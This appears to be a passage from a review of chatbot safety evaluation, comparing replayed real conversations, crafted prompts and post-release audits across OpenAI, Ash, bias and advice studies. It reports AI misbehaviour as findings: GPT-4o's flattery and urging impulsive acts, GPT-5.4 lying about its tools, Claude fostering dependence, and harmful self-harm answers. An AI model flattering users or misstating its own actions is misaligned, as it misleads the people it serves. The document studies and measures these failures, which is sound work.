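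The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, and the judge classified most of the remaining failures as unsignalled. The fall is good news, although Opus 4.6, the judge, was also one of the four models and so judged its own replies. The unsignalled classification is not very informative, because no user saw the new replies.

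A search based on mood can overlook ethical failures because some bad replies make people happier. A man who asks whether to stop paying child support until his former wife apologises may be delighted to hear that he is in the right, and the search would then miss the conversation. Only a judge that reads a random sample and applies a written rule about one-sided advice has a fair chance of catching that reply.

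## How replayed conversations compared with behaviour after release

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

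Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with other users', seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honest or useful advice.

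The A/B test used real traffic, so unrealistic prompts can't explain why it missed the model's flattery. It measured users' approval through thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and flattery increases approval. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the flattery worse.

Replay would probably have caught this failure if the judge model had been given a rule against flattery, because it was visible in single replies. For example, one enthusiastic reply to a user who says he is resigning tonight because his manager corrected his spelling would be enough to show it. But OpenAI's later study of replay doesn't track sycophancy either. The nearest of its 20 categories are "emotional reliance", which covers encouraging a harmful dependence on the chatbot, and "mental health", which covers reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid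 beliefs.

### The releases and the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A judge model labelled real and replayed replies for the 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concern the model's own conduct, such as lying about its tools.

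The researchers studied four successive models, so they had three changes to forecast. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real failure rates, but not before the release.

### Which failures would become more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know what will get worse. Williams and colleagues tested how well replay and Challenging Prompts predicted this for nine content categories and three changes of model, making 27 comparisons. The real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

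Each replay prediction compares a replay by the old model with one by the new model, so a fault in the replay that affects both models equally doesn't change the prediction.

The difference between 12 and 7 comes from only five cases in which the two methods disagreed. Both were right in seven others, and both missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. Three of the five disagreements concern extremism. No model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. That is fair, since a test that every model passes can't give any warning, but it shows that these particular prompts were too easy, not that hard prompts are misleading. The other two disagreements both concern help with violent wrongdoing.

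In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by less than 1.5×, replay was correct eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, which is not much better than chance.

Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so this wasn't a comparison of real and crafted prompts. Williams and colleagues expected crafted prompts to predict real rates no better than Challenging Prompts do, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

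### How common each failure would be

To compare a forecast with the real rate, the researchers use multiplicative error, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

$$\text{multiplicative error} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

If the real rate is 20 in 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2×. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

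| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
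| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× |

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For the 60 forecasts for the three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

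That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, and any method that captures this difference will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used unchanged as forecasts. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

#### Assuming that nothing changes

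Replay did not outperform the simple baseline of assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The score measures how surprising the real outcome was, given the forecast. If a method forecasts a failure rate *p* and the judge then flags *K* of *N* real replies, its score is

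$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

and lower is better. The researchers then averaged over the categories.

This score gives far more weight to common failures than to rare ones. The difference between the two methods was about 700 times larger for fabricated facts than for self-harm. Replay did much worse on fabricated facts, better by almost as much on lying about tools, and worse on calculator hacking (using web search as a calculator). Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored nearly the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method is better for serious but rare harms.

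Assuming that rates won't change is hard to beat as a forecast, because most rates don't change much between similar models, but it can't warn of a change. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replay predicted this almost exactly. In the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, replay's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight and less close in calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health.

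Mental health and emotional reliance are the categories closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o. The mental health forecast is based on only about six flagged replies, so chance could explain its error. The error for emotional reliance is more worrying, because the real rate rose about two and a half times while replay forecast a slight fall. Replay may have missed the rise because reliance builds up over many replies and replay tests only one.

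The 8 out of 11 result is also less helpful before a release, when a developer has only the forecasts and can't know which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate then moved in the forecast direction in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), replay forecast a fall but the rate rose, so a developer who relied on those forecasts would have been wrongly reassured.

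#### Turning Challenging Prompts into a forecast

To turn scores on Challenging Prompts into forecasts, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category on logarithmic scales,

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts and *q* its real failure rate. They fitted α and β to the three earlier models and then put in GPT-5.4's score. Three points are very few for this, but no more releases were available.

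Replay came closer to behaviour after release in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers calculated the p-value by considering every way of swapping which method came closer in each category while keeping the sizes of the differences. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favour replay at least as much as the real result did.

Nearly all of replay's advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 hadn't failed any of the Challenging Prompts in the last two categories, so the fitted lines gave forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 per 100,000. The real rates were 11.4 and 4.6.

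### Revisions to the GPT-5.4 forecasts

The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterwards they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real failure rates on 21 April, and then found two errors in their figures, both of which had favoured replay. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

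| Version of the forecasts | Replay closer than the old rates | p | Replay closer than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the real rates | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the real rates | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the p = 0.047 result isn't confirmatory, because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcome. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions even though the middle one looks much better.

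The first row matters most to a developer, who has to decide using only the forecasts available before the release. Those forecasts weren't clearly better than either alternative. In its announcement, OpenAI simply calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", so readers could easily think the published figures come from before the release.

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct common enough for their search to detect, and they found none in its real conversations. This was a weak test of the search, however, because there was nothing for it to find.

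### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated the two causes of error described earlier, an imperfect replay environment and changed conversations, by also having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations (5.4 → 5.4). The ratio of forecast to real rate is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

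The first factor on the right is the effect of the environment, and the second is the effect of the older conversations. The two can cancel, so that if the environment halves the measured rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

The environment was responsible for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The total error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

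This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't stop users from changing what they ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives some evidence that they have improved it. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 respond again to messages from its own conversations and compared the resulting failure rates for disallowed content with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the errors were small enough to be noise.

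But the 2.5× figure comes from two similar models released about three months apart. A new feature that changes what people use the chatbot for could make older conversations much less useful for predicting behaviour after release, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

OpenAI also tested whether outside researchers could get useful forecasts by replaying WildChat. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× when they replayed recent private conversations. WildChat's forecasts were clearly worse (p = 0.0001), but the gap was small given that its conversations were two or three years old and came from much weaker models.

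WildChat is less useful for choosing between two models. It identified the one with the lower real failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. But the models were successive versions from one developer, and models that differ more should be easier to rank.

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test with a larger group of models, so their figures differ from those of Williams and colleagues. Both teams also measured results when the judge couldn't read the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see.

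| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models replayed on WildChat | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Average error for misconduct, judge sees the reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Average error for misconduct, judge doesn't see it | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Hiding the reasoning made the forecasts only a little worse on average (p = 0.115 for the smaller group of models), but the effect was large for at least one kind of reply. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for replies that hide the model's uncertainty, as one would expect when the judge can't see what the model was uncertain about.

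A single forecast can also miss by much more than the average error. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a researcher measures 10 failures per 100,000 on WildChat, the real rate could therefore be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The errors were much larger in six categories connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

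However, WildChat did reveal a fault specific to GPT-5.1. The model showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, although the old conversations contained no examples to copy. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each kind of failure, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

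WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT, so they may predict the failures of OpenAI's models better than those of other developers' models. Neither test had a category for bad moral advice. The university team studying advice about family conflicts can use WildChat to compare its two chatbots, but it can't assume that the failure rates it measures are within a factor of 2.44 of the real ones.

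### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll's next comparison was quite different and produced the best result for crafted tests in either study. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers. Because developers have different rules about what content is allowed, the researchers didn't use OpenAI's categories. They used GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned, then ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

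Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations that test a model for dangers such as deception and undermining human oversight. Petri's conversations are entirely synthetic and run over several turns, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Even so, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

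Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The first is that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well that also determines how a model acts when the stakes are high. The second is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, and reflect rare dangers less than its designers intended. In that case both methods measure general quality. The second seems more likely to me as a reading of the figures, but only because both sets of scores improved over time. Two different tests could produce similar rankings merely by favouring newer models.

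An evaluator who only wants an overall ranking of models that differ widely may not need real conversations. Replay was designed to show how often a model fails and which failures have become more common in a new version, and an overall ranking can't show either.

The choice of judge is another reason for caution, because an OpenAI model assessed OpenAI's models alongside their competitors. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may well share the same preferences.

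### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published replay forecasts in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), as a pilot alongside its Challenging Prompts. It used them mainly to look for worrying increases, and concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". After the release, lying about tools more than tripled, and hate and emotional reliance more than doubled. Whether these increases count as "very significant" depends on the standard, since even lying about tools occurred in only about 0.2% of replies. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by stating in advance how large an increase would delay a release.

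OpenAI did not properly check its next forecasts, for GPT-5.5, against the model's behaviour after release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the time OpenAI could make the comparison, it had changed its software so much that it considered a fair one infeasible. It said it would prioritise such checks for future cards.

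The harassment figures show the effect of those changes. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast about 56 violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In June it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the category by then also included hate, and it found no significant difference between the two models. Most of the apparent fall therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured violations. Readers can compare two models' figures within one card, but not across cards.

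OpenAI also replayed coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, but that exercise compared Astra with its predecessor and didn't check a forecast against real use.

In all these studies, OpenAI judged its own models. A judge that misses some kind of harassment will miss it in both the replayed and the real conversations, so the forecast will look accurate. Close agreement between the two rates shows that replay can predict the judge's results, but it doesn't show that those results are correct.

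## Results for mental health, bias and everyday advice

OpenAI's replay studies used the same judge and the same rules for the replayed and the real replies, so the two sets of results could be compared directly. Studies of mental health, bias and everyday advice rarely allow such a direct comparison. When the failure rate from crafted prompts is far higher than the rate from real use, an evaluator needs to check whether both tests covered the same model and the same kind of failure, and what each rate is a percentage of.

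### Mental health

Stamatis and colleagues tested the mental-health chatbot Ash on crafted prompts and audited its conversations with real users. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth received research funding from the company.

The study's main crafted test uses 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ten concern suicide and self-harm, ten eating disorders and ten substance abuse. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, and a judge model classified each answer as potentially harmful or not. Ash's rate of potentially harmful answers was 6.2%. The rates for six general-purpose models ranged from 17.2% (DeepSeek V3) to 52.0% (GPT-5.1), although the lower figure is 18.0% in the study's abstract.

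The significance tests treat the 3,000 answers from each model as independent, but they answer only 30 different prompts. If a model reliably mishandles one prompt, its rate for that subject rises by ten percentage points. Ash's overall lead is large enough that it would probably remain with different prompts, but its lead on a single subject might not. DeepSeek V3 already did better than Ash on substance abuse, with 4.1% against 9.9%.

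For the audit, the researchers sampled 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They looked for conversations in which the user seemed at risk of suicide or self-injury but received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. They found none about suicide and three about self-injury.

Ash's failure rate was about 400 times higher on the crafted prompts (6.2%) than in the audit of user conversations (three in 20,000), but the two tests have too little in common for this ratio to show how much crafted prompts exaggerate its failures. The crafted prompts went to the bare model, while users talked to the full product, in which a separate classifier checks for signs of risk and triggers a banner with crisis resources. The crafted test counts harmful content and the audit counts missing resources, so a reply that explained a dangerous method and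 then gave a helpline number would fail the crafted test and pass the audit. Every crafted prompt also concerns a dangerous subject, whereas most of the 20,000 conversations don't involve suicide or self-injury.

The two tests also differed in the subjects they covered. Of Ash's 187 harmful answers to crafted prompts, 183 were about eating disorders or substance abuse, which the audit did not cover. On suicide and self-harm, the only subject in both tests, Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the crafted prompts.

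#### What the audit's failure rate is a share of

The three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. The study's abstract gives the second figure, but neither measures the chance of failure for a user at risk. Clinicians who read 600 random conversations found signs of risk in 1% of them. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations would show signs of risk, and three failures would be 1.5% of those.

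That estimate assumes that the judge found every failure. Discussing an earlier version of the study in *Chatbot Safety*, Insel (2026) pointed out that nobody knew how many episodes the judge had missed, so the reported figures were a lower bound. Insel, a psychiatrist who once directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, still found the results reassuring.

The random check of 600 conversations partly answers this objection, since all six at-risk users received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of all conversations end in a failure. But only about 1% of conversations involve any risk, so Ash could fail half of the users who need help and still be within this limit.

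The audit's rule is also crude. In one of the three failures, Ash calmed a user who had wanted to self-injure, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The audit counted this as a failure because Ash gave no crisis resources in that conversation, although the user had received some a week earlier.

Real conversations contained a case that few test writers would think of. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but Ash's model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

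#### The general models

Stamatis and colleagues did not audit the general models on real conversations, so we can't tell from their study whether Ash's lead carries over to real use. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT give some reason for caution. On the ten crafted prompts about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers almost four times as often as GPT-5 (44% against 12%). In real ChatGPT traffic, the rate at which OpenAI's judges flagged unsafe help with self-harm varied by a factor of only about 1.5 across the four models in its replay study. A large difference on ten prompts can therefore correspond to a small one among users, although the judges, rules and safeguards all differed, so the crafted result may still be correct.

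Another crafted test measures how often models directly answer 30 questions about suicide, some harmless and some dangerous. Ash did so 11% of the time, compared with 19% to 68% for the other models. Such a low rate can be misleading. One question asks for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, and Ash answered it directly only 25% of the time, while every other model did so at least 74% of the time. This could be caution or a failure to help, and Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that directness alone does not measure safety. All the models scored close to 100% on their other two crafted tests, which were too easy to show differences between them.

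Researchers can use simulated users to test general models in longer conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. A language model played 30 types of user, each with a specific vulnerability and intent, and talked to every chatbot three times as each type. This design can show which types of user a chatbot handles badly, but it can't measure how many real users are affected.

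#### OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports estimates from real traffic alongside scores on deliberately hard cases, which are Challenging Prompts rather than crafted ones. This allows a fairer comparison, because both sets of figures cover the same two versions of GPT-5, from August and October 2025, and the same written rules.

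| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Failures on hard cases, August to October | Fall on hard cases | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% to 8% | about 90% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% to 9% | about 60% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 3% | about 95% | about 80% |

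The first two columns of figures count users and messages that show signs of trouble, rather than bad replies from the model. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Roughly 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so 0.15% of users was about 1.2 million.

OpenAI published how much failure rates in real conversations fell, but not the rates themselves. A 65% fall could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

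The October version did better by both measures in all three areas. For psychosis or mania and for emotional reliance, it improved more on the hard cases than OpenAI estimated it did in real traffic. This is probably partly because the tests for these two areas were new and, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), came from cases that its existing models handled badly. For suicide and self-harm, the two improvements are about the same size, but the one in real traffic also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at the time.

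OpenAI also had clinicians compare the October version with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the October version, depending on the area, but agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. The October version's 97% on emotional reliance therefore measures how well its replies follow OpenAI's rules, and clinicians might well approve of fewer replies.

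### Bias

Researchers had doubts about abstract tests of bias before anyone published results from real user conversations. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three such tests with three more realistic tasks on seven models. In one abstract test, the model reads "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and has to say whom "he" refers to, then does the same with "she" in place of "he". Another measures whether a male or a female word is more likely to follow "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English.

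The model that looked least biased on the abstract tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks one time in seven, as chance would predict with seven models. Seven models are too few to rule out a weaker agreement between the two kinds of test, but these results give developers no good reason to expect that a model chosen by an abstract test would write fairer bedtime stories.

The researchers wrote the realistic tasks themselves, so this was not a comparison with real user conversations. Results also barely agreed across those tasks, so a model that avoids stereotypes in stories may still use them in language exercises.

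#### Changing the name in real requests

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used real requests to study bias. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. They took the first message of real conversations, had a model answer it with different stored names, and compared the answers. For example, one user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the stored name was Ashley, but only 5% of the time when it was Anthony.

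Chatbot replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some pairs of answers will fit a stereotype by accident. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that fit the reverse of the stereotype:

$$\text{net rate} = \Pr(\text{pair fits a harmful stereotype}) - \Pr(\text{pair fits its reverse})$$

If both names led to education projects half the time, a quarter of pairs would fit the stereotype, a quarter would fit its reverse, and the net rate would be zero. Ashley's rate is 50% and Anthony's is 5%, so 47.5% of pairs fit the stereotype (0.50 × 0.95) and 2.5% fit its reverse (0.50 × 0.05). If the judge treats every such pair as harmful, the net rate for this prompt is 45%.

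OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) tested whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. It found differences that reflected harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, though the rate reached about 1% in some areas on older models. Story-writing had the highest rate of any task. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly between names associated with different genders, races or ethnicities.

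The 0.1% figure doesn't quite measure how common the bias is in everyday use. The researchers sorted requests into 66 tasks in nine domains, but these tasks covered only about a third of the prompts. Their average gives each domain equal weight, regardless of how often people use it. They also supplied a name every time, while ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. The method changes only the name, so it can't detect bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about.

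The results for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers, and on a sample of public prompts it agreed with people about the direction of a gender stereotype 90% of the time. For pairs comparing Hispanic and White names, agreement was only 42%. GPT-4o found fewer racial stereotypes than gender ones, but this may partly be because it doesn't identify them as people do.

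Eloundou and colleagues did not use crafted prompts to test the same models for the same failure, so they can't say whether such prompts would have produced a higher rate. They found that real requests differ from those in earlier research, which often concerned credit scoring or screening job applicants. People are more likely to ask ChatGPT to write their own CV than to screen somebody else's.

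#### Political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) came closer to a direct comparison. Staff wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced more, especially if they were liberal.

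OpenAI then applied the same method to a representative sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias. This figure can't be compared with 0.138, because it is the share of replies with any sign of bias, while 0.138 is a score for how biased the replies are.

The denominator also includes replies to requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If one reply in 200 dealt with politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate both to the rarity of politically slanted questions and to the models' behaviour, but doesn't publish the share of such questions, so readers can't tell how much each contributes. Someone who asks ChatGPT about immigration needs to know the rate among political replies, which a developer could publish alongside the overall rate without revealing anybody's conversations.

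### Everyday advice

Most research on chatbot advice has used expert-written questions. Studies from 2026 instead take questions from public logs, but how each study selects and prepares them changes what its results describe.

#### Security and privacy

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched WildChat's 3.2 million conversations for questions about digital security and privacy. Removing toxic and non-English conversations, duplicates and very long messages left 1.7 million prompts. Three language models voted on which of these were relevant and selected 14,727, fewer than 1%. On a test set, this method found 86% of the relevant prompts.

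Kim and colleagues chose 270 prompts that asked for advice, 30 from each of nine categories, and ran each prompt ten times on each of five current models. Language models drafted a checklist of what a good answer should cover, and two researchers revised it. GPT 5.5 gave "good enough" answers to 98% of the prompts and Llama 4 to 47%. Two of the three judge models gave their own answers the highest average score, so the researchers averaged the scores of all three.

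The sample gives each category equal weight, so 98% is not an estimate of the share of real security questions that GPT 5.5 would answer well. The result also can't show whether expert-written questions are harder or easier than real ones, because earlier researchers who used expert-written lists of misconceptions and common questions tested older models and marked the answers differently.

By repeating each prompt, the researchers also found that the commercial models sometimes gave contradictory advice, even on prompts that received good answers on average. A single run would miss this failure. Someone who asks twice whether a suspicious email is safe to open could get two different answers. Llama 4 was the most consistent model but had the lowest average quality.

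#### Ordinary ethical questions

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied what language models leave out when they answer everyday ethical questions. Most of the questions come from WildChat, and religious organisations contributed others. The questions don't mention religion. Examples include "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" and a request for ways to support a mother who has lost her child. A judge model gave an answer full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious leader or religious practice, including meditation.

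Answers from 27 models mentioned religion less often than people in a US survey expected. The models mentioned it more often in response to abstract questions about death or meaning than to practical ones about grief, marriage or addiction. Most of the researchers work at religiously affiliated universities, and readers may well disagree about whether leaving religion out is a failure.

The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between the models' answers and people's expectations. The models were therefore bound to score low, and their scores don't show how common the omission is. The difference between practical and abstract questions is more informative, though the selection may have affected it too.

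The questions are also less natural than the real conversations they come from. An automated process extracted them, rewrote them to stand alone and translated some, and people then chose which to keep. "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" may have been part of a long message about a particular husband. The benchmark keeps the subjects people raise but leaves out most of the detail that makes real requests for advice difficult to answer.

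#### Handing over judgement

Some failures only become visible over a whole conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The two lead authors work at Anthropic. The team used Clio, the company's summarising tool, to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the model's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values.

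In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude "what should I say" about a romantic relationship, over 50 to 100 exchanges. Claude wrote every message for them, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending it. In another pattern, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and one said "it wasn't me".

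A test with single prompts would miss the first pattern, because a request for help with one text message is harmless and most people would call a well-written draft a good reply. The problem is that the user never goes back to writing their own messages. Replay could detect this only if the prefix were long enough and the judge were told to consider the whole conversation.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, although rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they would have missed dependence spread over many short conversations.

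Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. This fits OpenAI's experience with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and is another reason not to measure the quality of advice by user ratings. Conversations with this potential for harm also became more common among those that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

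Their only test with crafted prompts examined a preference model, which scores replies during training. The model sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. This points to a possible cause of Claude's behaviour, but the test didn't measure how often Claude behaves this way, so there is no rate to compare with the one from real conversations.

### How models refuse

Most safety tests count a refusal of a harmful request as a success. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how models word those refusals. They gave 16 models 200 unsafe prompts, 132 from the crafted test set SORRY-Bench and 68 from real users in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The models did not carry out the request in 77% of cases.

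Of these refusals, 90% were explicit and 70% gave an ethical reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%.

Models refused more gently when a prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, but about 40% of these refusals still described the request as wrong. A person thinking about self-harm may already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. A pass-or-fail test would count all of these refusals as successes. However, the 40% figure comes from a small number of prompts, and the researchers did not measure how users reacted.

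Li and colleagues pooled the crafted and real prompts in their main results, so readers can't tell from those results whether models refuse real users differently. They released their data, so another researcher could separate the two groups. The comparison is worth making because models may respond in a different tone to a user who writes "i just want it to stop, how many would it take" than to a prompt that plainly asks for a lethal dose.

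### Rates, rankings and kinds of failure

Only some of these studies offer two results to compare, and none of the pairs matches completely.

| Results compared | Same model? | Same failure? | Same denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash on crafted prompts and in the audit | Yes, but only the audit included the product's safeguards | No | No |
| ChatGPT on hard cases and in real traffic | Yes, but some safeguards also changed | Yes | No |
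| Political bias on written questions and in real traffic | Unclear which models the traffic sample covers | Same rules, but a score against a share of replies | No |
| Security advice on expert-written and real questions | No | No | No |

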